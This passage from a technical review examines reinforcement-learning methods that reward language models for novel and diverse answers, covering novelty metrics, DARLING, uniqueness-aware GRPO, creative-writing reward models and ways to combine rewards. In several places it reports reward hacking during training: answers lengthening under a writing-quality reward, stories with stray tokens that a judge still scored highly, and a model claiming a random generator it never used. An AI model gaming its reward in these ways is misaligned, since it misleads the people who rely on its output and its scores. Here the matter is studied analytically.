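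$$1 - \max_{z' \in M} \cos(z, z')$$

An answer's novelty score is one minus its similarity to the most similar other answer. If one earlier answer has a similarity of 0.98, the new answer scores 0.02, however different it is from the rest. An average over the whole memory could give it a high score. But using only the closest match gives little credit to a new method that appears twice in the same group, because each copy is the other's closest match.

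The memory is also short. It holds six answers per prompt, and each group in these experiments had six answers, so one fully correct group replaces everything stored for that prompt. A method missing from the last group can then count as new, even if the model had often used it before. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), which concerns agents that explore software, requires that a state count as novel only on the first visit. Otherwise an agent could keep earning rewards by cycling through a few states. Software allows an exact test for novelty because a program can record which parts of its code have already run, but ideas in a text are much harder to record.

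Hu, Jia and colleagues also compared three novelty scores while keeping the rest of their method the same. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average pass@16 on six mathematics benchmarks was 65.2% without a novelty reward, 67.9% when novelty was measured as surprise under the policy, 68.2% with 4-grams and 73.2% with embeddings. Comparing texts with embeddings added about 200 seconds to each training step, while 4-grams added about 37.

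An embedding combines a solution's topic, wording and reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the method. A change in any of the three can raise the novelty score. Two solutions to the same problem may also have similar embeddings because they share most of their numbers and terms, even if one uses algebra and the other geometry.

### Sorting answers by meaning

Another approach is to decide whether two answers are equivalent instead of measuring how similar they are. Li and colleagues use a classifier's decisions to divide a group into clusters of answers with the same meaning. This division is called a semantic partition. If $f_i$ is the size of the cluster that contains answer $i$, the answer's novelty is the share of the other answers that lie outside it:

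$$d_i = \frac{G - f_i}{G - 1}$$

In one example, two of four jokes about programming play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so it scores 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others, so they score 1.

In a group of eight stories about a girl and her dog, suppose five are about a lost dog, two are about a dog show, and one has an old dog as its narrator. Each lost-dog story scores 3/7, or 0.43, because three of the other seven stories are of a different kind. Each dog-show story scores 6/7, or 0.86, and the last story scores 1. The average, 0.61, is the share of all pairs of stories that differ in kind. Changing the dog's breed or the girl's name doesn't raise a story's score. But all differences in kind count equally, so a dog-show story would score the same whether the other stories were about cat shows or the end of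 the world.

The classifier's accuracy limits how reliable the scores are. On everyday prompts, Li and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels 78% of the time, more often than GPT-4o or o1-mini did. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so at that rate about six decisions would be wrong. For mathematics, they trained a separate classifier that was 89% accurate, but a language model had supplied the labels, so this figure measures agreement between two models.

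The comparison also includes wrong answers. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct and use the same method, and the other four each fail in a different way. If the classifier gives each failure its own cluster, each correct solution scores 4/7 for novelty even though the group contains no other correct method.

### Rewarding rare strategies

Researchers have to choose how much two solutions must differ to count as different. Li and colleagues counted two mathematics solutions as different if crucial intermediate steps differed, even if the general approach was the same. Hu, Wang and colleagues used a stricter standard, telling a judge to ignore such differences and group solutions by their overall plan. For example, solving a physics problem with conservation of energy and solving it with Newton's second law count as separate strategies, but using different coordinates does not.

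Their method, uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, samples eight solutions to each problem. The judge, a larger model from the same family as the policy, reads all eight together and sorts them into clusters. Training then divides each solution's GRPO advantage by a power of its cluster size:

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{f_i^{\alpha}}$$

The setting $\alpha$ runs from 0, which gives ordinary GRPO, to 1, which gives the strongest preference for rare strategies.

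Suppose six of eight solutions use a common strategy, and four of those six are correct. The other two each use a unique strategy, and one of them is correct. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct solution an advantage of 0.77 and every wrong one −1.29. With $\alpha$ at 1, the rare correct solution stays at 0.77, while the common correct ones drop to 0.13.

The same division applies to failures. The two wrong solutions that use the common strategy have an advantage of −0.22, while the wrong solution with a unique strategy keeps its advantage of −1.29. The method therefore discourages a failed unusual attempt about six times as strongly as a failed familiar one. This is a poor fit for creative work, where a new approach may need several tries before it succeeds. Applying the weights only to correct solutions would avoid the problem.

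The method also can't help when all eight solutions are correct, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero and dividing them by the cluster size leaves them at zero.

Hu, Wang and colleagues tested the method in mathematics, physics and medicine. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B as the average height of the pass@k curve from $k = 1$ to 256, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Uniqueness-aware |
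|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| MedCaseReasoning, medicine | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Ordinary GRPO left the model below its starting point on three of the four benchmarks. Uniqueness-aware training clearly improved the model on AIME and in physics, but on Humanity's Last Exam it only matched the starting point. With Qwen3-8B and up to 64 samples, it scored 0.217 on Humanity's Last Exam, while two other methods for preserving exploration scored 0.205 and 0.201. The differences in physics were smaller.

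A group of eight gives only a rough estimate of how rare a strategy is. A strategy that the policy uses 30% of the time will appear exactly once in about a fifth of such groups, and the method will treat it as unique. Larger groups would reduce these errors, but they require more compute to sample and a longer input for the judge.

### New to the model or new to the world

To test whether training had made the model's solutions more varied, Hu, Wang and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and counted those that shared a plan as one method. They measured how many of these methods the model found in 32 attempts. The trained model found more than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other sixteen. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, compared with two before training. They didn't report this test for ordinary GRPO, so the results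 don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding rare strategies.

The test counted only methods that people already knew, so a method no person had ever used would have added nothing to the score. For example, one of the five geometry methods uses similar triangles formed by a symmedian, a special line through a corner of a triangle. This method was rare enough that the untrained model missed it, but it came from a collection of existing solutions.

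Measuring novelty against a group of sampled answers or a reference model can't establish that an answer is new to the world. An answer may be rare in a group of eight sampled answers because it relies on a well-known theorem that the model seldom uses. A reference model may give an answer a low probability because it appeared only a few times in the training data, or because the wording is odd. Conversely, if a policy discovers a new proof and learns to give it every time, the proof scores zero against its group even though it is still new to mathematics.

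Checking novelty against the published record would require a collection that covers the relevant field, including older work and work in other languages. It would also require the model's training data, since a model can repeat something that never appeared in a journal. The search would have to match ideas, because matching words would miss an old theorem in new notation. Someone who knows the field would then have to decide whether any differences matter. The date matters too, because a result that is new when a model finds it can be published by someone else a month later.

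Searching the record for every answer would take a lot of computation. The main training runs in *ExTra* produced 768,000 answers each, over 250 steps with 512 prompts per step and six answers per prompt. A system could run fewer searches by using a group or a memory to pick out unusual answers, then searching only for those that are also correct. Even then, the search could only prove that an answer is old. If it found no earlier version, the collection might not contain one or the search might have missed it.

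## Judging correctness and quality where no checker exists

Stories, poems and open questions have no verifier, so designers use a substitute such as a reward model, a judge with a checklist, or a game in which good ideas win. The choice affects novelty as well as quality. If a reward model scores familiar stories higher, the quality term penalizes novelty, whatever weight designers give the novelty term.

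### Annotators prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the human preference labels used to train reward models contain a typicality bias, meaning that annotators systematically favor familiar text. They tested this on existing preference datasets and, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), found that annotators tended to choose the answer with the higher probability under a base model, even when both were equally correct.

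Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias, because a reward model that perfectly predicted the labelers' choices would reproduce it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude in an online summary of their work that mode collapse would occur even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization.

How far a model collapses depends on the size of the bias relative to the KL penalty. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality $q$ plus a small bonus for being probable under the reference model:

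$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Putting this into the earlier formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two stories are equally good, but one is ten times as likely as the other under the reference model. Without the bias, optimization leaves this ratio at 10. With the bias, the ratio rises to 100 if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and to 100,000 if $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.02, the more likely story has to score only 0.046 higher for the ratio to reach 100. A much stronger penalty would make the same bias almost harmless, so "perfect optimization" doesn't always lead to collapse.

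Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The familiar one may be clearer, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. Nobody can match stories for correctness in this way, so the size of the effect in fiction is less certain.

### Equally good answers with unequal scores

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of answers to open-ended requests with scores from six leading reward models and four automated judges. The study used 15 answers to each of 50 prompts, with 25 human ratings per answer. The correlation between the average human ratings and the automatic scores was substantially lower among answers that people rated about equally, and among answers on which people disagreed most.

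The experiment didn't test whether the scores favored familiar text. Part of the drop is a statistical effect that would appear even with a perfect scorer. Suppose the average of 25 ratings has a random error of 0.2. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect scorer's correlation with the averages is 0.93. Among answers of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation falls to 0.60.

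The result still matters for training because, under a weak KL penalty, even a small gap in reward can make one of two equally good stories far more common than the other. A reward model with arbitrary preferences among good stories would therefore reduce variety even without a typicality bias. With that bias, familiar stories are the most likely to remain common.

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different models give nearly the same answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this claim. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models mentioned a river in 80.5% of their answers, but the other answers included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas passed the similarity threshold that Jiang and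 colleagues used to identify convergence. They don't address the comparison with human ratings.

### A reward model taught by screenwriters

A reward model might judge stories better if it learned from experts and had to analyze the stories before choosing between them. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built such a model at Alibaba from more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each with a professional screenwriter's choice. Their generative reward model writes an analysis of both stories, covering points such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and then picks the better one, whereas conventional reward models output only a score.

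To teach the reward model the format, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyze every pair twice, with the stories in opposite orders. They kept about 1,400 pairs for which Gemini made the same choice both times and agreed with the screenwriter, and trained the reward model to imitate those analyses. They then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of +1 for a choice that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't. They weighted confident mistakes and unconfident correct choices by 1.5, and confident correct choices by 0.5.

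On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model of the same size agreed 54.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Li, Lei and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer. In each group of stories, they picked one at random as a reference and gave every other story +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if it didn't. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's stories in 59.1% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, and judged the rest ties. They also preferred the trained model's stories in 62.7% of comparisons with a model trained the same way but with a conventional reward model, so the better reward model produced better stories.

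These comparisons measured overall quality, so they don't show whether the stories became more alike. One part of the design may work against unusual stories. For the GRPO stage, the team added pairs without human labels, but only those on which several language models all made the same choice whichever story came first. Unusual stories are more likely to divide opinion, so this filter probably removes many of the pairs that would teach the reward model how to judge them. The remaining human-labeled pairs, more than 2,500 on which Gemini contradicted itself or the screenwriter, partly make up for this.

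### A penalty for breaking the instructions

Some requirements of a creative task, such as a word limit or a required first letter, are more objective than others. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Tencent that combines a check of these constraints with a reward model for writing quality, trained on 200,000 human comparisons. In the paper's example, a user wants an extreme sports equipment slogan that starts with the letter X and has at most 15 words. The reward model gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows both rules and 9.0 to one that breaks both.

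An answer passes only if it meets every constraint. A language model checks the answer against a list of constraints, so it can make mistakes that a program counting words would not.

Averaging the two scores may still reward a violation if most of the group fails the check. Suppose seven of eight answers break a rule. One of the seven has a writing score of 0.9, and the other six and the compliant answer each have 0.3. If passing the check scores 1 and failing scores 0, the averages are 0.45 for the well-written violation, 0.15 for each of the other six and 0.65 for the compliant answer. The group's mean is 0.25, so training would make the well-written violation more likely.

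RLMR prevents this by subtracting a penalty from every answer that breaks a constraint, and it recalculates the penalty for each group:

$$\delta = \frac{G\, r_{\max} + G\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{G - k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers that break a constraint, $r_{\max}$ is the highest writing score among them, and $\gamma$ is a margin. The penalty lowers even the highest-scoring of these answers to $\gamma$ below the group's new mean. For example, suppose three answers score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a constraint, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. Only the first answer has a positive advantage. If every answer in a group breaks a constraint, RLMR discards the group.

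The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. A language model scores WritingBench, while the other two benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.91% | 84.04% |
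| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training on writing quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Liao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking because the writing score kept rising. Training on constraints alone made the writing worse.

The penalty accounts for only part of RLMR's advantage. The method also skips groups whose scores are all very high or all very low. Without any group filtering, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only 0.21 above the simple average, but it kept most of its lead on ComplexBench, with 77.83%. In a human evaluation that allowed ties, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the writing-only model and 33.5% with the averaged reward. The abstract's figure of 72.75% matches neither result.

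A constraint check doesn't favor familiar text. A cliché and an original slogan both pass if they start with X, and the requirement may exclude the usual clichés. But only the writing score ranks the slogans that pass, so any typicality bias in that score remains. Liao and colleagues didn't measure diversity, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Stray tokens and a changing rubric

Another substitute for a verifier is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies to each answer. As a baseline in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction scored by a fixed rubric. The reward rose steadily, but the model's win rate against its original version soon stopped improving.

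The stories became more repetitive, and some began to include stray non-English tokens, in one case midway through the opening sentence. The judge evidently gave these stories high scores anyway. A novelty bonus based on surprisal could have made the problem worse.

Motwani and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The score on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

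Their remedy changes both how the judge scores stories and which criteria it uses. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares every pair of stories in a group of eight, and a story's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, the newest counts for 50% and the other four for 12.5% each.

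A judge that can't write better stories than the policy can still help if it recognizes the better of two. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two stories and $p$ the chance that the judge picks the better one. Keeping the story the judge prefers raises expected quality by

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\,\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

If two stories typically differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. The gain is zero if all the stories are equally good or if the judge is right only half the time. It is negative if the judge usually picks the worse story, as might happen when a strong but unfamiliar story competes with a weak but conventional one.

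Judging one criterion at a time matters for originality in particular. An overall verdict on 13 equally weighted criteria gives little information about any one of them. In the model Motwani and colleagues use, a close overall comparison gives only about 1/169 as much information about originality as a direct comparison of originality does.

On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 judges pairs of stories, the new method beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons, while the fixed rubric beat it in 57.5%. Three professional annotators preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The new method lowered the repetition score from 11.5 to 7.5, while the fixed rubric raised it to 13.6. The policy also kept 93% of its initial entropy under the new method, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric.

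Most of the improvement on FictionBench came from comparing stories in pairs. Pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric reached 69.6%, while scoring each story separately and gradually adding criteria reached only 55.7%. Gradually adding criteria appears to matter more for variety, since without this, entropy fell to 83% of its initial level within 300 steps.

Motwani and colleagues introduced originality last, at step 1,200 of 1,300, so that training for novelty would not make the writing less coherent. Their results give little support for this order. Models trained with three random orders had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench, matching or beating the planned order, although two of the three did worse on another writing benchmark.

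Adding a novelty bonus for stories whose internal representations in the model differed from those of the rest of the group lowered the win rate on FictionBench from 73.9% to 60.0%, but slightly raised the score on a third writing benchmark, from 80.9 to 82.2. Adding a KL penalty instead reduced the FictionBench win rate to 50.5%, which erased nearly all the improvement, so a penalty that limits reward hacking can also prevent useful changes.

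### Clues that have to work

In some creative tasks, an idea can be tested by whether it succeeds. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a teammate to several target words on a board and away from the others. For example, the clue "platform" could connect "chair", "altar" and "stage". Giving a good clue requires divergent thinking to find remote associations and convergent thinking to choose the one that fits.

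The policy writes a clue, and a frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, guesses which words it refers to. If $T$ is the set of target words, $N$ the other words on the board and $U$ the guesses, the reward is

$$r = \frac{|T\cap U|}{|T|} - \frac{|N\cap U|}{|N|} - \frac{|U\setminus(T\cup N)|}{|U|}$$

With four targets and three other words, a clue that leads to three correct guesses and one wrong guess earns $3/4 - 1/3$, or about 0.42. The policy also trains on guessing from prepared clues, with the same reward.

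No one has to rate the clue's creativity, but the reward still depends on the guesser. A brilliant clue gets a lower reward than an obvious one if it relies on an association that Gemini doesn't recognize. Many of the boards also have an obvious solution. Deshpande and colleagues drew the target words from one topic and the other words from another, so if the targets are "tide", "wave" and "salt", the clue "ocean" fits all three and none of the other words. Only the hardest quarter of the boards included targets from both topics. Their training setup therefore rewards accurate association more than originality.

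They trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on ten creativity and four reasoning benchmarks. The table gives selected results before and after training. For the vocabulary test, each model made 100 lists of ten words meant to be as unrelated as possible. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words among 1,000 | 201 → 101 | 158 → 106 | 259 → 283 |
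| Creativity of short stories | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% → 56.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 80.0% → 66.7% |
| GPQA | 41.4% → 47.0% | 52.5% → 54.5% | 61.1% → 59.1% |

Deshpande and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and diversity that changes direction with model size. The two smaller models mostly improved at reasoning but used far fewer words in the vocabulary test. The largest improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, usually by a small amount, but became slightly worse at reasoning. The researchers speculate that small models earn rewards by solving problems they have just become able to solve, while a larger model can already solve those and has to explore.

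The fall in vocabulary is the clearest part of this pattern. The reasoning results are weaker evidence because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the 1.7B model's gain and the 8B model's loss each amount to four of them. Three model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

Transfer to other tasks was also uneven. All three models improved at explaining jokes and at solving practical problems with limited tools. But the 8B model got worse at Connections, a puzzle that requires sorting 16 words into four related groups. This makes it more similar to Codenames than most of the other tests are. The model solved 47.2% of the puzzles completely, down from 50.8%. Its reasoning had become longer, and it more often broke the rule against using a word in two groups. With reasoning turned off, the trained and original models solved the same share of puzzles.

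The experiment doesn't show that word association caused the gains. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that the gains could have come from reinforcement learning in general or from the reasoning format. Training the same models for the same number of steps on an unrelated task with a verifier would help identify the cause.

### Grading associations directly

*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) also rewards remote associations, but uses language models to grade them. The models follow checklists based on measures from creativity research. They score how unusual a text's associations are, how many there are, how many categories they cover, and how fully the text develops them. The reward combines the four scores.

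Unlike a typical reward model, this one explicitly discourages familiar text. It also measures the number of associations and the detail in each, so it may favor a long story crowded with metaphors over a short one built on a single strong image. A grader may accept a forced connection if it is described persuasively, whereas in Codenames the same connection fails if the guesser can't follow it.

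The rewards had a correlation of 0.78 with human creativity ratings on a sample of stories. That is encouraging, but the correlation could break down once a model learns to exploit the rewards. Singh and colleagues trained for only 100 iterations and stopped early if the writing began to deteriorate, which limits what we can learn from their results about longer training.

Storytelling scores rose by 9.8% to 13.4% across three models. A language model also did this final scoring, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using similar models for training and evaluation risks circularity. Their code results avoid this problem because test suites checked whether the programs worked. On code, two models improved by 8.3% and 7.2%, while the third, Phi-3.5-instruct, got 1.5% worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that rewarding unusual associations may sometimes conflict with the precision programming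 requires.

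## Combining the two scores: sum, product and gate

A designer who has one score for correctness and another for novelty can combine them in three common ways. With $R$ for correctness, $d$ for novelty and $w$ for the weight on novelty, they are

$$r_{\text{sum}} = R + w\,d \qquad\quad r_{\text{product}} = R\,d \qquad\quad r_{\text{gate}} = R + w\,R\,d$$

Under a sum, an answer earns credit for novelty whether or not it is right. Under a product, an answer earns nothing if it is wrong or not novel. A gate gives full credit for correctness and adds a bonus for novelty only if the answer is correct.

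### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem. Five are correct and use the same method, one is correct by a different method, and two are wrong, each unlike any other answer. If an answer's novelty is the share of the other seven that differ from it, the five common answers each score 3/7 and the other three each score 1.

The table gives the resulting advantages. Here an advantage is an answer's reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation.

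| Reward | Each common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Sum, $w = 1$ | 0.04 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| Sum, $w = 2$ | −0.18 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| Gate, $w = 1$ | 0.29 | 0.86 | −1.14 |

With a sum, each common correct answer earns $1 + 3w/7$ and each wrong one earns $w$. Once $w$ passes 7/6, or about 1.17, the common correct answers fall below the group's mean, so training makes them less likely. Once $w$ passes 1.75, they earn less than the wrong answers. *GDEPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, shows more generally that adding other rewards to a correctness reward can give a correct answer a negative advantage. CoVO also uses a sum and has the same weakness.

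A product gives every wrong answer a reward of zero. In this example, it produces the same advantages as a sum with a weight of 1, but only because both wrong answers have the highest possible novelty.

The product has a different weakness, which is that it shrinks the learning signal when correct answers are alike. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct and identical and one is wrong. Each correct answer has a novelty of 1/7, only because the wrong answer differs from it, so its reward is also 1/7. Its advantage is 0.018, compared with 0.125 under a reward for correctness alone. The wrong answer's advantage shrinks from −0.875 to −0.125, so the model learns a seventh as much from the group. If all eight answers are correct and identical, their reward is zero, the same as for eight wrong answers.

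Multiplying correctness by novelty makes the average reward a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a problem has only one correct method, a model uses it with probability $p$, and its wrong answers all differ. A correct answer's expected novelty is $1-p$, so the average reward is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and zero for one that is always right. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, that multiplying by diversity can rank a varied policy with low rewards above a less varied one with high rewards. GRPO would still not train the model to be wrong half the time, because a wrong answer never outscores a correct one within a group.

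A gated bonus avoids both faults. It gives wrong answers no reward at any weight. In the group with seven identical correct answers and a weight of 1, each correct answer receives a reward of 8/7 and has an advantage of 0.14, while the wrong one has an advantage of −1.

The gate also provides a signal when all eight answers are correct, a case that plain GRPO cannot learn from. If seven are copies and the eighth is a new proof, a weight of 1 gives each copy an advantage of −0.11 and the new proof 0.75. *DSDR* (2026) uses this to argue for restricting bonuses to correct answers. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight answers right about 66% of the time, so if only correctness is rewarded, most of its practice on that problem teaches it nothing.

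When every answer is wrong, a gated bonus and a product are both zero, so the model learns nothing. A sum still gives a signal, but only about which mistakes are most unusual.

A gated bonus can also be too small to protect a rare method. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when all correct answers earn the same reward, the total push toward a method is proportional to the number of sampled answers that use it. In the eight-answer example, the total is 1.25 for the common method and 0.25 for the rare one. A gated bonus with a weight of 1 changes these totals to 1.43 and 0.86, so the common method still gains more. The rare method gains more only if the weight exceeds 7/3.

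The product gives totals of 0.18 and 0.61, so it favors variety much more strongly than a moderately weighted gate does, but the model learns less from it about correctness. These totals don't account for how training on one method affects the others.

### Quality scores and where zero lies

For stories, $R$ becomes a graded quality score. The three stories discussed at the start had quality and novelty scores of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9. A sum gives all three the same reward. A product gives them 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, so training favors the second story, which is decent and has a fairly fresh idea.

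A gate needs a threshold when quality is scored on a scale. If a story must score at least 0.4 for quality to earn the novelty bonus, the incoherent experiment gets only 0.1. The other two stories are still ranked by a sum, so they tie again at 1.0 with a weight of 1, and the fresher story wins only if the weight is higher.

A product avoids this tie but depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Training a reward model on comparisons determines only the differences between its scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the model's ranking of answers unchanged, but it can change their ranking by product. Suppose a familiar answer has a quality of 2 and a novelty of 3/7, and an unusual answer has a quality of 1 and a novelty of 1. The products are 0.86 and 1, so the unusual answer wins. If every quality score were 3 points lower, the products would be −0.43 and −2, and the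 unusual answer would lose because its higher novelty would multiply a negative score.

Li and colleagues chose multiplication partly because quality and novelty have different scales, which makes a sum hard to balance. Multiplying helps with the difference in scale, since doubling every quality score leaves a product's ranking unchanged. But the ranking still depends on where zero falls on the quality scale, so a designer who multiplies should first shift the quality scores so that they are all positive.

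Adding factors makes a product stricter. Albalak and colleagues used a baseline that multiplies quality by diversity and, in some runs, also by deviation. A story that scores 0.7 on all three gets a reward of 0.34, while one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.16, even though its average score is only slightly lower.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li and colleagues call their product method Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or DARLING. It multiplies an answer's quality by the novelty score from their classifier and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

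For open-ended requests, they trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, generating eight answers per prompt and scoring their quality with a reward model. The table shows the number of distinct answers on *NoveltyBench*, how often a judge preferred a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's (adjusted for length), and an Elo rating for creative writing, which is based on pairwise comparisons.

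| Model | Distinct answers | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

Plain GRPO removed more than half of the 8B model's variety. With DARLING, the 8B model became slightly more varied than it had been before training, and the 70B model became clearly more varied. Quality also rose more with DARLING than with GRPO at both sizes.

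DARLING's figures for distinct answers are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues trained its reward classifier on the same human labels as the classifier that scores *NoveltyBench*. The creative writing rating is a more independent check, and it improved by a wide margin.

When asked four times for the first website to check for a leather wallet, the original 70B model answered Amazon every time. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with reasons. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model chose 53 four times, while the trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. But three of the trained model's answers also mentioned a cryptographically strong random number generator that it had not used. The reward model evidently did not penalize this invention enough to prevent it.

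Li and colleagues also tried a sum, after converting both scores to a common scale. The sum produced 5.23 distinct answers and a preference rate of 53.2%, compared with 5.49 and 55.2% for the product. On another benchmark, the sum did slightly better on both creative writing and hard prompts. These differences are small compared with the gap between either method and plain GRPO, so including diversity in the reward mattered far more than how they combined it with quality. They compared the two methods only on open-ended requests. The choice might matter more in mathematics, where a sum can reward unusual wrong answers.

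In competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 3.51 points higher in pass@1 and 7.62 points higher in pass@128 than it did with GRPO, averaged over four sets of problems. Qwen3-14B-Base gained 10.16 points in pass@128. The paper reports a pass@1 gain of 1.90 points for the 14B model, but the benchmark results in the appendix average to a gain of 3.9.

The gains were largest on HMMT, the hardest of the four sets, where the larger model's pass@128 rose from 34.4% to 50.4%. HMMT has only 30 problems, so that is about five more problems solved. Still, pass@128 was higher with DARLING on all four sets and at both model sizes, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

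### What division does to a bonus

DARLING's result depended heavily on leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Restoring it reduced the 8B model's distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35. The division made much less difference for plain GRPO, which produced 2.08 distinct answers with it and 2.28 without it.

Li and colleagues attribute this to noise. If eight stories are about equally good and their quality scores differ by only a hundredth of a point, the division produces advantages as large as it would if some stories were excellent and others were terrible.

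The group with seven identical correct answers suggests a further reason. The product shrinks the correct answers' advantages to 0.018, which gives the model less incentive to repeat them. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this effect by raising those advantages to 0.38, exactly what plain GRPO would give them.

In mathematics, Li and colleagues found that the division had little effect. Pass@1 was 23.40% with it and 23.50% without it. They tested this with plain GRPO, where rewards are only 0 or 1. DARLING's rewards for correct answers range from 0 to 1, so the division could still matter there.

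Dividing after adding two rewards can also hide part of a bonus. *GDPO* (2026) illustrates this with groups of two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose that in one group, one answer beats the other on correctness alone, so their totals are 1 and 0. In another group, one answer beats the other on both correctness and novelty, so their totals are 2 and 0. After the division, the advantages are 1 and −1 in both groups, so the better answer in the second group gets no extra advantage for its novelty.

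*GDPO* proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them, which gives advantages of 1 and −1 in one group and 2 and −2 in the other. But if the novelty score isn't gated, it can cancel the correctness score. In the group with seven identical correct answers, normalized correctness is 0.38 for each correct answer and −2.65 for the wrong one, while normalized novelty is −0.38 and 2.65. With equal weights, the two scores add to zero for every answer, so the model learns nothing from the group even though one answer was plainly wrong.

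### What subtracting the mean does to a bonus

Leaving out the division doesn't remove every distortion. An answer that differs from the rest of its group raises the other answers' novelty scores as well as its own. Their higher rewards raise the group's mean, which GRPO subtracts from the differing answer's reward.

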